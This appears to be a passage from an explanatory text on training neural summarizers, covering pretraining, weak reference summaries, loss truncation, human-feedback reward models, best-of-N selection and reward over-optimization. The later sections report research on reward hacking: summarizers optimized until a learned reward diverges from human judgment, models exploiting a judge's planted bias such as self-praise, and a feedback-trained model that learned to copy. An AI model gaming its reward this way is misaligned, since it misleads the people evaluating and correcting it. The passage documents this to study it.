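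Comparing the two GPT-2 rows is more informative because both use the same model and articles. Adding "TL;DR:" raised the average of the three scores by 6.4 points. GPT-2 had evidently learned from web pages that a shorter version of a text follows this phrase, though nobody had set out to teach it that.

### Pretraining by restoring damaged text

GPT-2 learned by continuing text, while three models from the same year learned by restoring text that a program had damaged. Restoring text is closer to summarizing, because the model takes in a whole document before writing something based on it.

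T5, introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), used the simplest version. The program removes 15% of the tokens at random and puts a marker in each gap. For example, it might remove "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week". The model must then produce the missing words for each marker. The loss is again the likelihood loss, with the missing words in place of a reference summary.

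*BART* (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) damaged the text more thoroughly. It replaced stretches of text, three tokens long on average, with a single marker each, so the model also had to work out how much was missing. It then shuffled the sentences and trained the model to reproduce the whole original document. In smaller trials, the shuffling helped on CNN/Daily Mail but made no difference on XSum. The full-size model beat the previous best on XSum by about six ROUGE points, and on CNN/Daily Mail it scored 44.2 on ROUGE-1, well above lead-3.

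Pegasus, which learned to regenerate whole missing sentences, comes closest to summarization itself. In *PEGASUS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) looked for sentences that resembled a summary by calculating each sentence's ROUGE-1 score against the rest of its document, then removed the highest-scoring ones. This worked at least as well as removing random or opening sentences. ROUGE is a poor measure of a finished summary's quality, but here it only had to pick out sentences that shared many words with the rest of the text, and a bad pick did little harm among hundreds of millions of documents.

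Pretraining helped most when there were few summaries to learn from. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of Pegasus and an identical network that had not been pretrained. On a dataset of four million news headlines, pretraining raised ROUGE-2 by only 0.9 points. On a dataset of 18,000 emails, where the task was to write the subject line, it raised the score from 7.4 to 18.9. Pretraining T5 also produced a modest gain on a large dataset, CNN/Daily Mail, where ROUGE-2 rose from 17.6 to 19.2.

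### Ten examples instead of 200,000

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the full-size Pegasus on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 pairs from each of twelve datasets. With 100 pairs, it roughly matched the ROUGE scores of the network without pretraining on eight of the twelve, although that network was trained on 20,000 to 200,000 pairs. With 1,000 pairs, it beat the best previously published scores on six.

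They also had crowd workers rate summaries from 1 to 5, with the source text in view. Here are the average ratings, by the number of pairs used in fine-tuning:

| Summaries | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written references | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Pegasus, 10 pairs | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Pegasus, 100 pairs | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Pegasus, 1,000 pairs | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
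| Pegasus, all pairs | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

Ten examples are too few to teach a network to read a news article and pick out the main point, so the model must have been able to do most of that already. Fine-tuning mainly showed it what kind of summary the dataset contained. Reddit stories needed more examples, perhaps because their styles vary so much, as the researchers suggest.

The Pegasus paper concludes that its model reached human performance on all three datasets, a stronger claim than the ratings support. A model counted as matching people if its summaries were not rated significantly lower than the human-written references, but a small study can easily miss a real difference. On the Reddit stories, the fully trained model tied with the references at 3.2 in one experiment but scored 2.8 to their 3.3 in the other. Stiennon and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that the model's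 Reddit summaries were worse than people's.

On CNN/Daily Mail, even the network without pretraining passed the test, with a rating of 2.9 against 3.1 for the references. Either the test was too lenient or the references were not very good.

### Defects in the references

Stiennon and colleagues found that the references were often poor. On a scale from 1 to 7, their raters gave lead-3 summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles an average of 6.23 and the references 5.54. Lead-3 summaries are about 50% longer, which helps them cover more, but the researchers estimated that lead-3 would still score 5.68 at the references' length. They worried that the raters had made mistakes, so they checked the judgments themselves.

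In 20 of 143 cases, the raters preferred lead-3 by three points or more. They preferred the reference by a similar margin in only seven. Of the 20 references, 13 left out a key point of the article. The news sites often wrote their bullets for readers who had just seen the headline, and the dataset doesn't include headlines. Ten of the 20 contained information that was not in the article, so at least three had both faults. The researchers concluded that the raters had judged reasonably.

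The audit covered only these lopsided cases in detail, so it doesn't show how common milder faults are. Still, the 20 cases alone lowered the references' score relative to lead-3 by about half a point, which is large compared with the usual differences between models. A model could therefore imitate the references perfectly and do no better than a program that copies the first three sentences.

A model trained to imitate summaries can, however, write better ones than those it learned from. Raters gave T5, fine-tuned on these same references, a score of 5.92 at almost exactly the same average length. This is probably because the faults vary from writer to writer, and a model that writes the most probable summary leaves out most of what only one writer in ten would have added. T5 also copied more from the article, which lowers the risk of mistakes. About 69% of its word pairs matched the article,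 by a measure that allows gaps, compared with 37% for the references.

This averaging can't help when most of the references share the same fault, as they do in XSum. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators read 500 BBC articles, each with its reference and the summaries of four models. Three annotators marked every part of each summary that the article did not support, and recorded whether it misstated something in the article or added something from outside it. The table shows the percentage of summaries with at least one word that all three marked.

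| Summaries | Any unsupported content | Misstates the article | Adds to the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC references | 76.9 | 7.4 | 73.1 |
| See and colleagues' model | 75.3 | 19.9 | 63.3 |
| Narayan and colleagues' model | 78.5 | 17.7 | 71.5 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 79.3 | 19.1 | 68.1 |
| Transformer with pretraining | 73.1 | 16.9 | 64.1 |

(A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.) The references score so badly because journalists often give a full name, date or place only in the opening sentence, which XSum removes from the article and uses as the reference. In a later study by Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, raters gave XSum's references 0.37 out of 1 for faithfulness.

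The journalists' additions were presumably true, though Maynez and colleagues did not check them. When annotators looked up the models' additions on Wikipedia or Google, they found that over 90% were wrong. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. See and colleagues' model wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". UKIP's leader at the time was Nigel Farage, so the model had probably added the first name that usually follows "UKIP leader". The summary's ROUGE-1 score was 45.7, far above that model's average of 30.

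The likelihood loss encourages such guesses. If a reference gives the year as 2016 and the article never mentions it, a model can lower its loss only by assigning some probability to years that the article doesn't contain. After training on thousands of references like this, the model learns to include extra details in a BBC summary, but it has to guess them because it doesn't have the journalist's notes.

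Pretraining gave the model some knowledge to draw on. About 35% of the pretrained transformer's summaries were either faithful to the article or at least true, compared with 25% without pretraining. The pretrained model was also the most faithful of the four. But the references explain only part of the problem, because all four models misstated the article more than twice as often as the journalists did.

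BART, which was stronger than any of these four, made the same kind of error after fine-tuning on XSum. Lewis and colleagues gave it a news report about fish that protect coral reefs off Fiji by eating algae. It wrote a fluent summary but attributed the findings to "a study in the journal Science", which the report did not mention. In another summary, it wrote that a power company had cut off "millions of customers", while the excerpt printed beside it gave the number as nearly 800,000. Lewis and colleagues point out the first error but not the second, and describe the output as generally accurate.

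### Skipping the examples that teach guessing

One remedy is to keep the bad references out of training, but nobody can read through millions of references to find them. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, used the model's loss to identify them. A detail that isn't in the source is hard to predict, so a reference that contains one tends to have a high loss.

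They tested this on Gigaword, a dataset for training models to write a headline from the first sentence of a news story. They read 300 of the dataset's headlines, and 35% contained facts missing from the sentence. One said that a Microsoft upgrade would be available on Thursday, though the sentence gave no day. Headlines with added facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. Of the headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% contained added facts.

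Their method, loss truncation, has three steps:

1. Train the model on all the data in the usual way, because early in training the loss is high for nearly everything and says little about quality.
2. Keep a record of the losses on the last 10,000 examples, and work out the cutoff above which a chosen share of them falls.
3. Continue training, but skip every example with a loss above the cutoff.

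The model still learns from the full dataset how to write fluent headlines, since a headline with an invented day can be good English. The later training steers it towards headlines it could have worked out from the source.

In the Gigaword experiment, Kang and Hashimoto skipped 60% of the examples. Only about 35% of the headlines contained new facts, so the method must also have skipped many sound ones. Some of these were probably just long or unusually worded, which also raises the loss.

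The method improved the headlines anyway. On a quality measure based partly on human ratings, the model rose from 0.58 to 0.70, while a measure of how varied its headlines were fell from 0.98 to 0.88. The researchers then added a selection step, in which the model writes many headlines and the program picks one at random from the tenth with the lowest loss. Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each headline came from the article:

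| Headlines | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Loss truncation with selection | 3.79 |
| Human-written | 3.63 |
| Ordinary training, searching for the most probable headline | 3.51 |
| Ordinary training, random sampling | 2.96 |

The model's headlines were rated slightly higher than the human ones, which is less surprising given that a third of the human ones contained facts that weren't in the source text. The two bottom rows come from the same model, so choosing more probable wording accounts for a large part of the improvement. It is harder to tell how much truncation contributed to the rest, because the factuality test included neither truncation without selection nor selection with an ordinary model. Selection also made the headlines much less varied, although that matters little to someone who wants one good headline.

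The benefit of truncation barely showed in ROUGE-L, which was 23.2 with truncation and 22.8 for ordinary models with similarly varied output. Kang and Hashimoto had expected this, because a model also scores higher on a reference-based measure when it reproduces invented facts from the reference summaries.

### Replacing and correcting the examples

Loss truncation can only discard a bad reference summary. Now that language models summarize well, researchers can replace it with a better one. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains on summaries written by large language models instead of the dataset's weak references, with labels on the spans that the source doesn't support. The labels identify the harmful words, which the plain likelihood loss can't distinguish from the rest.

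*TrueBrief* (2026) gets a similar effect by deliberately damaging good summaries. Its program replaces some of the names and other specific items in a reference with related but false ones, leaving the sentence structure alone. In a second mode, a language model paraphrases parts of the reference and adds claims that can't be verified from the source. The summarizer then learns to prefer the original to the damaged copy. In the Penholt example, one summary would have "five months" and the other "two months", so the training would target the number rather than the choice between "shut" and "close". But the method assumes that the original is faithful, which would be a mistake for XSum.

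*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) starts from the model's own summaries of hospital stays, so it doesn't depend on a human reference being right. A detector marks statements that the patient's record doesn't support, such as a medication or procedure missing from it. The model rewrites only those parts, and the cycle repeats. The corrected summaries are then the preferred examples in training. The detector checks only for unsupported content, so a summary that leaves out an important diagnosis would pass.

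## Training a summarizer on human comparisons

People can also judge a model's own summaries, but training produces far too many for them to read. In the OpenAI experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, each model wrote a million summaries during its final stage of training, while people compared only about 65,000 pairs in the whole project. A reward model learns from these comparisons to predict which summary a person would prefer, and can then score everything the summarizer writes.

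The method has three steps, starting from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries:

1. Collect comparisons. Several models summarize the same post, and a rater chooses the better of two summaries.
2. Train the reward model to predict the raters' choices.
3. Train the summarizer by reinforcement learning to write summaries that get a high reward.

Stiennon and colleagues went through these steps several times, adding comparisons of the newest models' summaries to the old ones.

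### Turning choices into scores

The reward model begins as a copy of the fine-tuned summarizer, with an added output layer that produces a single number. It takes a post and a summary and returns the reward, r. For each comparison, training reduces this loss:

- loss = −log σ(r of the preferred summary − r of the other summary)

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Here, that probability is the model's estimate of how likely a rater is to choose the first summary.

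Suppose a rater compares two summaries of the Penholt item, one with repairs lasting five months and the other two months, and chooses the correct one. If the reward model scores the correct summary 1.2 and the false one 0.4, the difference is 0.8. The sigmoid of 0.8 gives the rater's choice a probability of 69%, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 31% and the loss 1.17. Training would then adjust the parameters to raise the correct summary's score and lower the false one's.

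This loss can distinguish a false number from a harmless synonym, which the likelihood loss can't. If two summaries differ only in using "shut" or "close", raters will split about evenly, and the loss is lowest when both summaries get the same reward. If they differ in using "five" or "two", raters who check the article will nearly always choose "five", and the loss keeps falling as the reward for "five" rises further above the reward for "two".

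The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every score would not change the result. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero.

An alternative to comparisons is to have people rate each summary, say, from 1 to 10, and train the model to predict the rating. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried asking for absolute scores in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an earlier OpenAI study whose summarizers mostly learned to copy sentences. People found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently. In tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as exact scores.

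### Staying near the starting model

In the third step, the summarizer writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and another network estimates what score to expect for that post. Summaries that beat the estimate become more probable. The summarizer doesn't simply maximize r, however. Its full objective, for a post x and a summary y, is:

- R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) ÷ π_start(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability the current model gives the summary, and π_start(y|x) is the probability the model gave it before reinforcement learning. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, and β sets its strength. The average of the logarithm over the summaries the model writes is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

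Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05, and their 6.7-billion-parameter model finished with a KL divergence of 14, so its typical summary had become e^14, or about 1.2 million, times as probable as before. The change per token was modest, a factor of about 1.4 for a summary of 40 tokens. The average penalty was 0.05 × 14 = 0.7, so moving this far was worthwhile only if it raised the average reward by at least 0.7. By the sigmoid formula, a reward advantage of that size corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three.

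The penalty keeps the model's output varied. Without it, the model could put nearly all its probability on a single high-scoring summary of each post and stop producing alternatives that might be better. The penalty also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model learned from. The reward model's scores for very different text are unreliable, because no rater has compared anything like it.

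Collecting new comparisons during training also helps the reward model judge unfamiliar summaries. Ziegler and colleagues trained one Reddit summarizer with a reward model that they kept updating on comparisons of the summarizer's latest output, and another with a reward model that had only seen summaries from before training. Raters preferred the first summarizer's output 71% of the time.

### An early test on 2,500 summaries

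In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) showed that a learned reward could work better than ROUGE even with little data. They used an existing set of 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles, with ratings from five crowd workers for each summary. A reward model trained on these ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the ratings of summaries it had not seen, compared with below 0.3 for ROUGE, even though ROUGE had a reference summary. The reward model did slightly better when trained to pick the higher-rated summary in a pair than when trained to predict the ratings themselves.

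The researchers then took a summarizer that selects sentences from an article and rewrites them, and trained the selecting part once with ROUGE as the reward and once with the learned reward. Three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles. Summaries from the learned-reward version averaged 2.20 on a three-point scale, compared with 1.75 for the ROUGE version, and were rated higher for 75% of the articles, compared with 15%. The learned-reward version had a lower ROUGE-1 score, at 39.2 against 40.9. Twenty articles is a small test, and part of the improvement was less repetition. Six of the ROUGE version's summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the learned-reward version's.

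### Results on Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned models on the 123,169 filtered Reddit posts and their TL;DRs, then collected 64,832 comparisons. Before reading the post, each rater wrote down what the two summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. The early batches compared the fine-tuned models' summaries with one another and with the references. Later batches included more than 8,000 pairs in which both summaries came from the same feedback-trained model. Reinforcement learning needs no reference summaries, so they could use a larger set of 287,790 posts for that step.

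"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" measured success by how often raters preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the one the poster had written. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger with only supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43%. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback, it was about 70%.

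The feedback models wrote longer summaries, and longer summaries tend to cover more of the post. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the raters' choices from which systems wrote the two summaries and their relative lengths, then calculated the result for equal lengths. This lowered the feedback models' scores by about five percentage points, to about 65% for the larger one. Length accounted for about a third of the larger model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

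One example is a post by a 20-year-old man who is nervous about his first date. He is going to cycle to the beach with a girl he met at a festival, and he wants advice. His own TL;DR calls it a "first date after 3 years in a relationship", which is confusing even to someone who has read the post. The supervised model's summary mentions the girl, the beach and his questions, but not that he has never been on a date. The feedback model's summary mentions that it is his first date, along with the cycling, his nerves and his request for tips, but leaves out that he has already met the girl.

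Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The feedback models did better than the supervised ones on all four, most clearly on coverage. The larger feedback model's summaries got a perfect 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the references.

These gains took thousands of hours of raters' time for the comparisons and about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for the larger model (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). The researchers couldn't afford to test how well a model would have done if the raters had spent the same time writing summaries for it to learn from.

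### From Reddit to news

Stiennon and colleagues then gave their Reddit models CNN/Daily Mail articles to summarize, without any further training. The table shows average ratings for overall quality on a scale from 1 to 7. All the models except T5 have 6.7 billion parameters.

| Summaries | Average length in characters | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, fine-tuned on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
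| References | 314 | 5.54 |
| Model fine-tuned on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Model with feedback training on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| Pretrained model, prompted with examples | 142 | 4.60 |
| Model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |

The feedback model scored close to the model trained on news summaries and 0.84 points higher than the one that had only imitated Reddit summaries. Imitating Reddit summaries seems not to have helped with news, since the model that did so scored below the pretrained model. The feedback model must have learned something more general from the raters' comparisons than how to summarize a Reddit post.

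Length again explains part of the difference in ratings. An extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.38 points higher among the imitation model's news summaries and 0.87 points higher among the feedback model's. The feedback model's summaries were 48 characters longer on average, which at these rates would account for between 0.2 and 0.4 points, or at most about half of the difference.

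The researchers suggest that the feedback model would have scored higher still if its summaries had been longer. That is plausible, but the summaries varied little in length, so there is no direct evidence of how good they would be at 300 characters. The abstract accurately calls the model's news summaries nearly as good as the references, but the lead-3 row shows that the references were a low standard.

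### What the reward model got wrong

The larger reward model was sensitive to small changes in meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97% of the time. When raters made small edits to improve summaries, the model scored the edited version higher in 83% of cases, and a separate group of raters preferred the edited version in 84%.

The larger reward model was less reliable when an edit that improved a summary also made it shorter. It scored such edits higher than the original only 63% of the time, while people preferred them 76% of the time. Most of the posts in the training data ask for advice, but in one forum people only tell embarrassing stories. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from that forum, the smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two times in three. The larger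 model made this mistake about one time in four.

Such errors do little damage while the reward model is only comparing ordinary summaries. They matter more when a summarizer trains on the scores, because it can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Not every error can be exploited like this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task (2026)* gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every output. It still ranks the outputs correctly, so training on it does no harm. But a summarizer can exploit a bias towards length, because it can always write more.

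### Picking the best of N

Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without reinforcement learning. The summarizer writes N summaries of a post, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The summarizer needs no further training, but it has to write N summaries for each one kept.

Stiennon and colleagues used a formula for how far this moves the output from that of the original model:

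- KL = log N − (N − 1) ÷ N

For N = 64, log N is 4.16 and 63/64 is 0.98, so the KL divergence is about 3.2. Even N = 512 gives only 5.2, while the larger model reached 14 through reinforcement learning.

The formula comes from comparing a summary's probability before and after selection. If u is the share of the model's possible summaries that have a lower reward than a given summary, the chance that the other N − 1 attempts all score lower is u^(N−1). Any of the N attempts could be the one selected, so selection multiplies that summary's probability by N × u^(N−1). The average logarithm of this factor over the selected summaries is log N − (N − 1)/N.

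This formula assumes that the model almost never writes the same summary twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is in general only an upper limit. If a model gives only two answers, each half the time, the true KL divergence never exceeds 0.69, however large N is. The formula should be close for moderate N when summaries are a few dozen tokens long, because any exact wording is improbable.

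Best-of-N can also be used to compare ROUGE directly with a learned reward, since a program can select summaries by either. Stiennon and colleagues generated up to 2,048 summaries per post with their 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and had raters compare the selected summaries with the references. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries at a smaller N than selecting by any of their reward models, and its best result was much lower.

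The larger reward model agreed with raters on 62% of pairs of summaries from the feedback model, while ROUGE did no better than chance. Raters found these summaries harder to tell apart than those from the supervised models.

### When a higher reward means a worse summary

A learned reward can also become a poor guide to quality when a model is optimized too strongly against it. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers against an earlier version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and had raters compare the results with the reference summaries. Strong penalties kept the summarizers close to the starting model, and their summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, the predicted preference kept rising, but the raters' actual preference levelled off and then fell. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.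 The most extreme model they describe had a KL divergence of 250 from the starting model, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final models.

Researchers call this over-optimization. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Paulus and colleagues saw another instance when training on ROUGE gave them broken sentences.

Measuring overoptimization precisely takes a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimized responses against them, and used the gold model to measure the quality of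 the results.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-N selection: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

In these formulas, α describes how quickly the responses improve at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimization lowers the score (it is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty). Both depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 attempts per response. With 60,000 attempts, the score falls back to about where it was with 64. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-N formula from experiments with up to 1,000 attempts, then tested it with 60,000, where it predicted the gold score well.

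A model could be optimized further against a larger reward model before its gold score began to fall, and the score peaked higher. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than chance. The size of the model being trained made little difference to over-optimization. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

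Random error in the reward can explain only part of the pattern. Suppose the reward equals the true quality plus independent noise, both following a bell curve. If quality and noise vary equally, quality still rises with the reward, but on average only half as much. For quality to fall, the error has to grow as the model's responses become less like the text the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers among which the longer ones were always better. It learns to favor length, and optimization then produces answers far longer than any in its training data, at lengths where adding more text no longer improves them.

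"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also reports that the KL penalty was less useful than its second purpose would suggest. The penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was no higher than without it. Stopping training early would have had the same effect. The paper warns that this result may depend on its training settings, and the result doesn't mean that developers can let a model move any distance from its starting point.

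A gold model stands in for human raters, but whatever it prefers counts as good by definition, so the experiments leave out cases in which raters choose a summary that only looks accurate.

### Newer work on the limits of a learned reward

Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model, as Stiennon and colleagues did, should postpone over-optimization. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that k rounds would raise the final score in proportion to log k, so each extra round would help less than the one before. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds on small models that followed general instructions, again with a larger reward model in place of raters. The reward models became harder to exploit, but for most versions of the method the gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimization remained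 after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far, as Stiennon and colleagues had done, worked much better than the alternatives tested.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the number of comparisons affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the greatest possible improvement grows roughly as:

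- √(the smaller of log M and K)

M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and provide no information about the rest. The best a model can do with this data is find the best of those 2M, and the best of a random sample improves very slowly as the sample grows. Once the model's distance from its starting point exceeds log M, moving further brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. A developer should therefore increase the allowed distance only as log M grows.

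They tested the rule by having a 70-billion-parameter reward model label 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and by selecting from up to 8,192 responses. The predicted curve fitted the best scores closely. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better in two of the noisier tests, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. If the improvement were strictly proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%. Stiennon and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their summarization data, where each doubling of the comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points; doubling the model's size raised it by 1.8.

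A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better summarizer, either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models (2026)* describes experiments with reward models that reason in writing before they give a score. These models consistently did better on test questions than reward models that scored immediately, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, when another model trained on their scores.

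Some methods now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but overoptimization still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* found that the formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

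*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs (2026)* lists two kinds of reward that developers use besides those from human comparisons: automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and scores from a model judge. Summaries have no single correct answer to check, so a model judge is the more natural choice. The judge usually works from a rubric, a written list of what a good response should contain.

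Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when such a judge has a known bias. They gave a small model extra reward for a feature unrelated to the task, such as praising its own answer, and tracked the judge's score with and without the bonus. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the bias. The score with the bonus kept rising, while the score without it stalled or fell. On a test of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with an unaltered judge, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

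The model learned to exploit a bias sooner if good answers already tended to have the favoured feature. A preference for longer summaries is a bias of this kind, since longer summaries often cover more. Wang and colleagues planted the biases they studied, so their experiments can't show how often an ordinary judge would cause the same problem.

Researchers who train summarizers this way now check whether the model is exploiting its reward. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization (2025)* rewarded a model for keeping to the topic of its sources. The model could have exploited this by repeating topic words, but two of the researchers read 200 of its summaries and found no such repetition. They partly attribute this to a penalty on length.

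## What human raters disagreed about and what they missed

A reward model learns to predict what raters choose, whether or not they choose well. OpenAI's researchers ran into this problem a year before their large Reddit experiment. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarizer whose summaries raters preferred to Reddit posters' own 96% of the time, then found that it mostly copied sentences.

### A summarizer that learned to copy

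The researchers started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Raters read a Reddit post or a CNN/Daily Mail article and picked the best of four summaries. The researchers collected 60,000 of these choices for each dataset and used them to train a separate model for each, without first training it to imitate reference summaries. For comparison, they trained one version of GPT-2 only on the reference summaries, and another on the reference summaries and then on the raters' feedback.

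To test the models, three raters compared summaries of each of 1,024 posts or articles, and the majority decided. The table shows how often they chose the model with feedback training alone:

| Compared with | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on references | 97% | 80% |
| Fine-tuning followed by feedback training | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written references | 96% | 84% |
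| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% |

The feedback model lost only to lead-3, and it worked in a similar way. Although nobody had designed it to copy, it copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail. The version that had imitated references first did so 6% and 30% of the time.

The researchers called their models "smart copiers" because the models skipped useless openings when copying. For Reddit posts, 28% of the feedback model's summaries began with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% did so when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". Pretrained GPT-2 also avoided copying such openings, so feedback may have taught the model little beyond copying more.

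On CNN/Daily Mail, the model that had only imitated references averaged 31.1 over three ROUGE scores, compared with 28.7 for the feedback model, yet raters preferred the feedback model on 80% of the articles. The researchers suspected that the problem lay with the raters, although such a conflict usually counts against ROUGE.

### Accurate copies or a quick way to check

Ziegler and colleagues read 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and counted those that made only statements the source supported:

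| Training | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Fine-tuning, then feedback | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Fine-tuning only | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Pretraining only | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

A sentence copied whole usually stays true. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined parts of different sentences into something false.

The instructions to raters may explain the copying. They required raters to mark down information that wasn't in the source and, for news, quotations that didn't match the article word for word. They had no rule against copying. The pretrained model sometimes copied, and those summaries were accurate, so raters chose them and training made copying more common. If this is right, the raters did what the researchers asked, and the instructions were at fault.

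That explains why raters preferred the copier to the other models, but not why they preferred it so strongly to the reference summaries, which people had written. Raters also preferred lead-3 to the references, on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that some raters may have checked whether a summary was copied instead of judging whether it was good, because checking is much quicker. They concluded that the raters had not been evaluating the quality the model was supposed to learn.

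Later evidence supports the second explanation better for Reddit than for news. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters more carefully, and those raters also preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries for news articles, with good reason. But they thought simple extraction was poor on Reddit.

Length may account for part of the difference between the two studies. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters model summaries of 55 to 75 tokens. Stiennon and colleagues limited their Reddit references to between 24 and 48 tokens, after finding that those under 16 were usually bad. Ziegler and colleagues describe no length filter, so some of the references that lost to the copier were probably too short to include much of the post.

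The high preference scores could not have revealed the problem, because the raters who tested the model came from the same workforce as those whose choices had trained it. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of test "perilous". A high score shows that the model has learned to produce what these raters prefer, including anything they prefer out of bad habit.

### How often people chose the same summary

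During data collection, 5% of the questions went to five different raters. Ziegler and colleagues later took a sample of 100 and had two of the paper's authors answer each one. This is how often two people picked the same summary out of four on TL;DR:

| Pair | Same choice |
|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% |
| An author and a rater | 38% |
| Two raters | 46% |
| Two authors | 61% |

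These figures come from the paper's appendix table. The main text gives 46% as the agreement between authors and raters. The researchers make the same switch for the study's other task, so they probably copied the wrong row.

Raters agreed with one another more often than with the authors. This could be because many raters shared a standard that the authors did not, such as a preference for copied sentences. But this is weak evidence, because the rate of agreement between authors and raters is uncertain by about five points in either direction.

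The authors disagreed with each other on 39% of the questions, although they understood the task and were trying to do it well. All four summaries often had faults, so choosing one meant deciding which faults mattered least. These disagreements also made careless raters hard to identify, since an honest rater would often disagree with the authors too.

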